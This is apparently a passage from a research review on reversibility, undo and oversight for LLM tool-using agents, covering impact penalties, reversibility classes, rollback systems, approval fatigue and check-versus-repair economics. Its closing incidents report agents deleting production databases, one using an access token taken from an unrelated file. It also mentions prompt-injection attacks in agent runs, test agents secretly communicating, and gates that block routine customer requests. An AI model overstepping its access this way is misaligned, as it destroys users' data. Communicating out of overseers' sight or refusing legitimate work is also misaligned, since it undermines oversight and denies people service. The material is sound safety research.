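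### Results from 2026

Researchers have begun to try similar ideas on agents based on language models, which now work in settings far messier than a gridworld. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents that work for different teams ask each other for favours, some of which can harm a team that is not present. Without a penalty, 43.9 per cent of these risky favours did harm. A penalty for harming the absent team lowered this to 24.1 per cent, but it also made the agents less helpful. They granted 70.5 per cent of requests instead of 77.5, and the success rate of those who asked fell by the same amount. When automatic checks instead told agents what their earlier changes had broken, the agents could go on granting favours and choose safer ways to carry them out. That makes sense, because an agent told what it broke can change its method, while one told only that harm is penalised may find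 it simplest to refuse.

*RLVP* (2026) rewards agents for completing a task and penalises bad steps along the way. On simulated system administration and customer service tasks, agents trained only on results learned to succeed but broke rules such as "read before you change anything". With the penalty, they broke almost none and still succeeded. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model in that test rarely completed the tasks either way, so the result doesn't show that a capable agent could be that careful without completing fewer tasks. Someone also had to write these rules down, so the method is closer to Weld and Etzioni's constraints than to a general measure of impact. The same is true of POLAR, a system that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions. POLAR is related to the early abort and blocks an agent's actions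 if they are hard to reverse.

### Whether subgoals bring their own restraint

In all of these methods, a designer adds restraint to an agent that would otherwise have none. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proposes that ordinary subgoals already include restraint. It distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues to achieve something else.

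Suppose a man cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. But he has no cocoa, and while he is out buying some, he cares very much that the oven, eggs and milk stay usable. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, and it comes with unstated constraints against spoiling anything the cake still needs.

This premise seems right and fits the distinction between task and cleanup well, but one commenter pointed out that the constraints can't be absolute. A head chef who closes a restaurant for renovation makes every other chef's work impossible for weeks, and may still be doing the best thing for the restaurant. A measure that ignores duration would allow this because the kitchen can reopen, but it would also allow a ten-year renovation. The agent has to weigh the interruption against the benefit, so it needs to know what the kitchen is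 for.

Wentworth and Lorell then place the baker in a restaurant, where he is one of several chefs and cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting any ingredient that might be useful. He puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Nearly every dish needs clean plates and free counter space, so he leaves plenty of both and may wipe down a counter for someone else. Attainable utility preservation would penalize him for wiping that counter, so an agent built on this idea should do more than avoid impact.

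A commenter objected that these chefs are working towards the same end. Agents that know this about each other will coordinate anyway, and the example doesn't show how a chef would treat anyone else. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that a chef might be quite happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

Wentworth and Lorell answer that by adding the premise that the constraints are much the same for many different terminal goals. If almost everyone in the restaurant needs plates, counter space and money, a chef who leaves these available gets in almost nobody's way, whatever the others are trying to do. An agent could then respect such constraints throughout the world without having a terminal goal. They hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning it would let people stop and correct it. They offer this as a research direction and suggest training many copies of a system to work together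 and seeing what happens.

Turner and colleagues' results with random rewards give the premise some support, at least in small grids. But many goals need not include everyone's, so someone has to decide whose needs count before the agent can look for the needs they share. One commenter replied that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another remembered a friend playing loud music in the woods at night. The others thought it harmless because no people were near, but the commenter kept thinking of the animals asleep in the trees.

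The commenter who had raised the point about the chefs' common end also predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. A defender of the idea replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and that it would leave the robots for others to use. This answer works only if the constraints hold, which the commenter doubted. In his experience constraints tend to be either "brittle or crippling". A strict rule to keep everything reversible forbids almost any action, and a looser one leaves gaps that a clever agent can exploit. He would rather have an agent that roughly knows how reversible its actions normally are, and that stops and asks the person in charge when an action might be less reversible than that, though an agent with only shared constraints may not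 have anyone in charge.

The defender answered that hard constraints were only an illustration and that the agent could respect something more like property rights. Another commenter had described how these might work. The agent would price everything its actions use up or damage, down to noise and heat. Like the penalties earlier in this section, prices avoid paralysis, but they let the agent cause any damage it can afford. The prices also have to be roughly right, and people's reactions to an agent may be too complicated for it to work out how to price lost trust.

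Conflict with adversaries is a more basic difficulty. In policing and war, one side succeeds by making the other side's plans fail, and it does better if it is unpredictable and takes resources before its opponent can. It has no reason to clean up for its opponent's benefit. Defenders of the idea replied that much useful work, such as research on AI safety, involves little conflict, so the argument could still hold where it matters most.

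A last reply is that the chef is careful because the restaurant needs the other chefs, and an agent powerful enough to need nobody would lose that reason. Its restraint would end just when people could no longer enforce it. Designers could try to make restraint one of the agent's own aims, so that it wouldn't depend on needing anyone, which is arguably what Wentworth and Lorell have in mind. But they also say that a chef's restraint needs no "special sauce" because it follows from his wanting the restaurant to succeed. An agent without a terminal goal has no such larger goal for restraint to follow from, so its designers would have to add the restraint by some other means.

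## How well undo works for AI agents that use software tools

Agents based on language models act through tools, so what they can undo depends largely on the tools. A language model only produces text, so it sends an email through a tool call. It writes a request that names a tool, such as "send_email", and fills in the address and the message. Ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output.

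*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers, what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world, because only the first can always be rolled back. A program can delete the model's context after a certain point, and the model continues as if the deleted part had never happened. But any email the agent sent during that part is still in the recipient's inbox, and such changes may be impossible to undo.

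Rolling back only an agent's context can make things worse. If the agent returns to a point before it made a payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, adds that a language model tends to word its second request slightly differently, so other systems treat it as a new one.

An agent's record of what it has done can also be wrong without any rollback. Suppose it renews a subscription for $1,200, the payment service charges the account, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 office workflows in paired runs, one normal and one with a lost confirmation. Agents using two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. In pairs where the normal run succeeded,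 they completed only 46.7 per cent of the runs with a lost confirmation. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing the task and recovering from the fault.

A common way to prevent duplicate actions is to attach a key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In the three workflows whose services checked these keys, every competent run recovered and no action was duplicated. In five others, where nothing blocked repeats, retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials, with or without keys. An agent that retries safely with one service could therefore charge a customer twice with another.

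### Five classes of tool call

Before making a tool call, an agent would benefit from knowing whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of calls on this basis, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Go ahead, then report it |
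| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never do it without authorisation |

The budget for R2 is close to the reversal budgets that Canonaco and colleagues suggested for planning. R1 applies only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a post therefore doesn't count as restoring the earlier state if people have read it.

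A call's class can depend on its arguments, since the same tool may preview a file edit or carry it out. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi then labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. The irreversible tools make up 57 per cent of those that change something, but this figure does not measure how often agents call them.

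These labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter, and 6 were more lenient. Only one of the 31 tools labeled "restorable" kept that label.

The match rate of 51 per cent comes from a single reviewer, who is also a coauthor, so we can't use it to judge how accurate the registry is. It does suggest that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. For example, suppose an agent closes a support ticket and the system automatically emails everyone who follows it. Under the registry's convention, the emails are incidental and all that matters is whether the agent can reopen the ticket, but a reviewer who counts the emails will call the same action irreversible.

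### The hints that tools already carry

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach hints to its tools, for instance that a tool is read-only, that it may be destructive, or that it is open-world, meaning it deals with things outside a closed set of systems. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to class read-only tools as R0, open-world tools as R4, other destructive tools as R3, and the rest as R1.

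The comparison was possible for 481 tools, and the hints gave a different class from the registry for 118 of them. No combination of hints leads to R2, because the hints don't cover compensation or its cost. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. The hints would require approval for 41 tools that the registry would let through, and the registry would require it for the other 20. Nobody has established which classification is right in these cases. Under the protocol, hints are untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious one could label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

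### Trying out the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo procedures that such labels rely on. In the file tests, an agent edits a file, somebody else may edit it afterwards, and a program then tries to remove the agent's edit. They compared three methods: restoring a saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and using a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

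| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Each result held for all four versions of the test file. Whole-file restoration destroyed the later edit. The merge could keep it when the edits were in separate paragraphs, because removing one edit and making the other then gives the same result in either order. When the edits were on the same line, the program had to leave the decision to a person.

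The program Git stores successive versions of a project as commits. Its standard way to undo a commit while keeping the files is called a soft reset. This worked for ordinary commits, but in the middle of a merge it brought back the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by cancelling the undo if it wasn't, which left both commits in place.

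The tests with SQLite, a small database engine, found other gaps. Deleting a newly created table usually restored the database, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. Few people would mind, but strictly speaking this is compensation, not undo. A more serious problem was that the tool for changing data committed each change before it reported back, so no transaction was open when the agent sent the standard rollback command. The test program could write the old value back if it had saved it and nobody had changed that row in the meantime.

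Closing a browser tab sounds harmless, but there may be unsaved text in it. When the researchers reopened a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox, text in a plain text box came back. In Safari the box was empty. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics, was lost in all three browsers, while text that the page itself had saved after every change came back in all three. So "close tab" has no single correct class. It depends on the page, the browser and how the user tries to get the text back. (The researchers operated the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference.)

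These were small tests on made-up data, with two to four versions of each case, and Waghmare and Sufi chose them to check particular claims. The results can refute a claim that an undo always works, but they don't measure how often it works in practice. Each edit was complete before the next one began, so the tests didn't cover overlapping edits. In real use, a colleague might save a file just after the guard checks it and before the program restores the old copy.

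### How often would an agent have to ask?

A good classification might let agents do harmless things without asking. To estimate this, Waghmare and Sufi went through 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and retail. Without running the agent again, they counted the calls at which each policy would have made the agent stop for approval.

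In 949 of the runs, the data the agent read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

| Policy | Approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
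| Five classes with a session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 |

The session guard treats a call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Such calls include visits to web pages, since even a request for a page can carry data to whoever runs it. The classes stopped 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, and all 11 depended on treating page visits this way. When the researchers counted the visits as ordinary reading, the classes stopped 18 attack actions, the same as the simple rule.

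The classes did not reduce the number of approvals in this test. They required about 1.6 per run, slightly more than asking before every write. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Saved copies removed only one approval, because few of the agent's actions were changes to private files. They might remove many more for a coding agent that mostly edits such files.

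### When the user changes their mind

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who watches an agent work and changes the instructions halfway through. They sort the agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. They class sending an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would call it irreversible because the recipient has read it. The right classification depends on whether it matters what the recipient knows.

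Their cost principle covers actions that conflict with the new instructions. If an action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it has an inverse, undoing it usually takes little effort. If it is compensable, the agent has to spend resources compensating for it, and if it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it, but it is a useful reminder that even a smarter model can't unsend an email, although it might have waited before sending it.

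The researchers then work out how far back the agent should go. Suppose it has taken $n$ steps, and $i_{\text{bad}}$ is the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions. Their rule is to keep the first

$$k^* = i_{\text{bad}} - 1$$

steps and redo the rest. They prove that this minimises the cost of compensation plus the cost of wasted work under three assumptions. Whether the steps kept are compatible with the new instructions depends only on the compensable and irreversible ones. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper, and it never reduces the wasted work. The proof is short, since keeping more steps would keep the conflict, and keeping fewer would cost more.

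The rule is optimal only among methods that return to a single point in the history. Suppose an agent has emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner and then booked a photographer, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The rule returns to the point before the email, so it also cancels the photographer, even though the user still needs him for the barbecue.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks, including event planning. Agents that followed the rule discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for agents that started again. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 and gave the two methods similar scores, 3.07 and 3.17. Agents that read the new instructions but carried on scored 2.78, and those that ignored the instructions scored 1.99.

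The ratio depends a lot on the design of the test. The user always changed their mind immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action, and the change contradicted that action, so going back one step was enough. In a further simulation without a real language model, the change came after all such actions, and the ratio fell to about 3.7. The agents that followed the rule wasted fewer steps but processed more tokens (pieces of text), about 137,000 per run against 117,000 for those that started again. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that followed the rule scored 2.07, no better than those that ignored the user, while those that started again scored 2.48.

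The tools were also simulated, and the researchers had labelled each tool's class in advance. Agents never had to work out whether they could cancel a booking, and never relied on a cancellation that turned out to be impossible.

### Looking for a way back before each call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to reverse a tool call before allowing it. A person first records how each tool's effects can be reversed, for example that one tool undoes another exactly or compensates for it with some loss. When the agent proposes a call, the gate searches these entries for a sequence of inverse actions and checks their conditions against the current records.

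Each inverse action $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores the author's confidence $w$ in the entry, and a compensation with loss $\ell$ scores $w(1-\ell)$. Effects that leave the system, such as messages, score 0. The whole sequence is only as good as its weakest action:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The program blocks the call if it finds no sequence or if the best one scores below 0.8. For instance, a compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, so the call goes ahead.

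Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The average reward for completing tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. At the retailer, it fell by more than 0.2, or about half, for each of the two stronger models.

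The blocked calls suggest why. At the retailer, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which may be hard to reverse but are what customers contact a shop for. The gate checks only whether the agent could undo an action, regardless of whether the customer wanted it.

The gains at the airline may come from blocking changes rather than from the search. In one variant, Kang and colleagues kept only the entries for exact inverses. The airline has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the tested model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of entries. Perhaps weak agents make so many wrong changes that they do better when they change nothing. The researchers also never carried out the inverse sequences that the program found, so nobody knows whether those sequences would have worked.

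### Compensation as part of the workflow

Other systems let the agent act but have a way to recover if a step fails. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) takes the saga, a database method for undoing completed steps when a later one fails, and applies it to groups of agents that work on one plan. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system cancels the hotel and the train. Because a model may forget early steps in a long task, the system also keeps a record outside the models' contexts of what each agent did and why, and which operations depend on which. It uses this record to work out which parts of a plan a failure affects. Separate agents with short contexts check the results, since models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

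Chang and Geng report more consistent plans and better adaptation to disruptions in tasks such as coordinating travel and cooking a Thanksgiving dinner, but a plan can be consistent even if a cancellation fails. They also promise that a failed workflow returns to its original state, which a saga can't guarantee if a hotel charges a cancellation fee. According to Kang and colleagues, the compensations come from the language model rather than a programmer.

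Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this approach. It raised the reward in 7 of the 18 combinations but, like POLAR, roughly halved the stronger models' reward at the retailer. They warn that their version is not a faithful reproduction of SagaLLM.

STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. It divides a repair into short transactions and saves the state before each one. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so that it can reverse them, starting with the latest. A single number for the severity of the fault determines whether a transaction commits or the undo agent reverts it. This protects against repairs that do damage, but only if the number reflects that damage. If a repair brings a website back but deletes the only copy of yesterday's logs, the severity may fall and the transaction commits. *Advancements in Cloud-Native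 Systems* (2026), a research review, lists this kind of rollback among the useful practices for agents, but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Rollback gets harder when one task touches several systems. An agent may edit local files, add rows to a database and call a web service, and each of these systems tracks versions in its own way or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with each change. A coordinator could then revert the whole task, using snapshots where a system has them and compensating actions elsewhere. The paper lists among the open problems how to revert one agent's changes without reverting those of other agents writing to the same data.

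### Going back with the lesson learned

An agent that returns to an earlier state and forgets everything since will probably make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restoring the environment and the agent's context while keeping a separate memory of what went wrong.

The system saves a checkpoint before each action. From time to time, or when the agent asks, a reviewer (the same language model with a different prompt) decides whether the current attempt is still promising. If it isn't, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. It then sorts what the agent has learned by whether it still holds after going back. For example, the agent can remember that a drawer was empty, but it must not assume that it is still holding a key it picked up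 after the checkpoint.

Yu and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require research with tools. Average success rose from a plain agent's 39.2 per cent to 47.0 on the household tasks, from 62.9 to 69.4 on the science experiments and from 71.9 to 76.5 on the research questions. In the science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9 per cent of tasks on its own. Rollback alone raised this only to 69.4 per cent and the memory alone only to 70.5, but using both raised it to 76.8.

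The rollback method had the best success rate in eight of nine comparisons. On the research questions with the strongest model, an agent that only reflects on its mistakes did better, scoring 52.6 per cent against 50.7 per cent for rollback. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which leaves few steps for a second attempt. Rollback can also fail because the reviewer misjudges the cause of a mistake and sends the agent back to an approach that doesn't work.

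These results all come from environments that the system could restore, either simulations or files in the agent's own workspace. They are good evidence that returning to an earlier state helps an agent finish its task, but none of these agents had to undo an action with effects outside those environments, such as sending an email.

### Correct labels, successful restoration and later work

Few agent systems have any form of rollback. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory in June 2026 and found it in 27, about 6 per cent. That count includes correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last of these is the rarest. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

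The more recent studies do report numbers, but they measure different things. For undo to work, someone has to label the action correctly, the undo has to restore the earlier state, and other people's later work has to survive it. Among these studies, only Sufi's review provides evidence about the labels, since Zhai and colleagues and Kang and colleagues took theirs as given. Yu and colleagues relied on successful restoration but measured how often the agent then finished its task. Sah and colleagues checked whether each action took effect exactly once, which matters a great deal for payments but doesn't involve anyone else's changes. Only Waghmare and Sufi's small tests on files, Git and SQLite measured whether later work survived.

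In one of those tests, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. This restored the database's original state exactly but destroyed the new row. In another, a guard detected the new row and blocked the deletion, which saved the row but left the agent's mistake in place. A benchmark that checks only for the original state would give the first result full marks and the second none, even though the first destroyed somebody's work.

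## Choosing between checks beforehand and repair afterwards when deploying an agent

A company that deploys an agent has to decide which actions to check beforehand and which mistakes to repair afterwards. Checking every action wastes time on harmless ones, but repair alone isn't enough because some harm can't be undone. The choice depends on a few quantities that the company can at least roughly estimate.

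### What a check is worth

Suppose an action turns out to be harmful with probability $p$. With probability $d$, someone notices the harm in time to repair it, and it then costs $r$, which includes both the repair work and the residue, the harm left after cleanup. If nobody notices in time, the harm costs $L$. A check that stops a share $q$ of the harmful actions pays for itself if its cost per action, $c$, satisfies

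$$c < q\,p\,\big(d\,r + (1-d)\,L\big).$$

Suppose an agent updates customer records, and one update in 100 is harmful. People notice nine in ten of the harmful updates. A noticed one costs 20 euros and an unnoticed one costs 1,000. If checking each update before it is made stops 80 per cent of the harmful ones, the check is worth $0.8 \times 0.01 \times (18 + 100)$, or about 0.94 euros per update. About 0.80 euros of this comes from stopping harmful updates that nobody would have noticed.

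| Change to the example | Value of the check per action, in euros |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| Repair costs half as much | 0.87 |
| People notice 99 per cent of the harm | 0.24 |
| People notice only half of the harm | 4.08 |
| Nothing can be repaired | 8.00 |

In this example, a company that wants to rely on repair should therefore invest in noticing mistakes before investing in cheaper repairs.

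The cost of a check includes its false alarms. In the example, 99 updates in 100 are harmless. If the check wrongly blocks 5 per cent of these and each false alarm costs 2 euros in delay, false alarms add about 0.10 euros per update. At 20 euros each, they alone cost more than the check is worth.

Mistakes can also build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model in which an agent takes a share $a$ of its actions without review. Reviewing an action costs $c_r$, and an unreviewed one does an expected harm of $h(1+\beta a)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is then

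$$(1-a)\,c_r + a\,h\,(1+\beta a).$$

If errors don't spread, the company should review every action when the harm from an isolated action, $h$, is greater than the cost of a review, $c_r$, and otherwise review none. If errors do spread and $h$ is less than $c_r$, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is $(c_r - h)/(2\beta h)$, as long as this is no more than 1. In one example, $c_r$ is three times $h$ and this share is 78 per cent, so people should still review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

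### When someone else bears the loss

The rule counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company that considers only its own costs may skip a check that is worth having. The law can make the company pay for harm afterwards (liability) or require precautions beforehand (regulation). *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which is better.

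Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than the authorities do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

The other two factors favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or its victims may never sue. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing a million euros of damage. A check that reliably prevents this is worth up to 1,000 euros. But if the company has only 200,000 euros and victims sue half the time, it expects to pay 100 euros, so it has no financial reason to buy a check that costs 300 euros.

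*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion paper by Shavell (1983), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is usually best. This seems right for agents. Developers usually know much more than a regulator about what a particular tool call will do, which favors liability. But liability works poorly when a small start-up can't pay for a hospital's lost records, or when an agent overcharges thousands of people by 2 euros each and probably nobody will sue.

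Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It recommends asking whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions, but the evidence on how people handle approval requests gives its argument some support.

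### How people handle approval requests

The same study examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' software made with Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way. The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because a Claude model classified the calls and sometimes misclassified them as involving a human. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents spend much of their time on files they can restore.

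Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while an automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

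With $q = 0.136$, the check on customer records is worth 0.16 euros instead of 0.94. At 60 euros an hour, 0.16 euros pays for about ten seconds of a person's work. After 50 requests, the check is worth 0.06 euros. The automated check would be worth 1.05 euros.

Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check had let through, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. However, the testers had nothing at stake, and someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check its default. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

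Other studies found that people approve requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions.

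*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns against systems that learn from past approvals, because people may have given those approvals out of habit or fatigue.

Asking a reviewer to check more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, of which 8 are irreversible, and 1 per cent of both the reversible and the irreversible calls are harmful. A harmful irreversible call costs 1,000 euros and any other harmful call costs 20. A tired reviewer who sees all 1,000 calls and stops 5 per cent of the harmful ones saves about 14 euros a day. A fresh reviewer who sees only the 8 irreversible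 calls and stops 17 per cent of the harmful ones saves about the same amount, with less than a hundredth of the work.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In terms of the rule, they rely less on $q$ and more on $d$. This works only if harm happens slowly enough for someone to step in.

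### Where the average cost misleads

A certain loss of 1 euro and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million euros have the same expected cost. But a company that would go bankrupt if it lost a million euros has good reason to consider the second worse.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second test for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if its expected loss is no greater than a threshold $\delta$ or the cost of not acting, and the probability of losing more than $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose that $\delta$ and the cost of not acting are both 1 euro, and $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100,000. An action with a 50% chance of losing 1 euro passes. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5,000 euros has the same expected loss of 0.50 euros but fails the second test.

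The second test treats a loss of 2 euros and a loss of 2 million the same, so a company would still want a separate limit for losses it could not survive. Such small probabilities are also hard to verify. If harm occurred in 3 of every 1,000 actions, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,000 actions. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 300,000 actions without harm.

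The average number of damaged files is also a poor guide to repair costs when many copies of an agent share a fault. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one customer's file and have a 1 per cent chance of corrupting it. The company can repair 50 files at 20 euros each, and each further file costs 1,000 euros. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 files need repair, which costs about 200 euros, and there is almost no chance of more than 50. If all the copies share one fault that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, the expected number of damaged files is still 10, but the fault damages all 1,000 files when it appears. Repairs then cost 951,000 euros, which makes the expected cost 9,510 euros.

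A model can make the same mistake for different users. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of several cases in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in the coding agent Codex. Most commonly, the model tried to change the home directory setting to a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the real home directory. The users had given it full access without the usual protections.

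A company can also wrongly assume that its agents are independent. For example, the evaluation organisation METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated test agents had been communicating. Using one copy of a model to check another may have a similar weakness, because both may miss the same mistake.

### Three deletions and a recovery

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the running system. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

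Lemkin was told that the database could not be rolled back, but he wrote in posts quoted by LatestLY (2025) that the rollback worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback includes database changes. Recovery was possible, but Lemkin had the wrong information about it, and good information is one condition for reliable cleanup. The documentation also said that a rollback discards everything changed since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so in a busy app it could have destroyed other people's later work.

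In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how the agent ran into a problem with its login details in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were on the same volume.

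PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Newer clients were still being billed, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it keeps off-site backups for disasters, even for customers who have not set up their own. PocketOS had noticed the deletion within minutes but could not restore the data itself, and for more than 30 hours it did not know whether Railway could. The recovery did not make up for the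 Saturday the rental businesses had lost.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. But Railway says narrower tokens existed, though it admits its website didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

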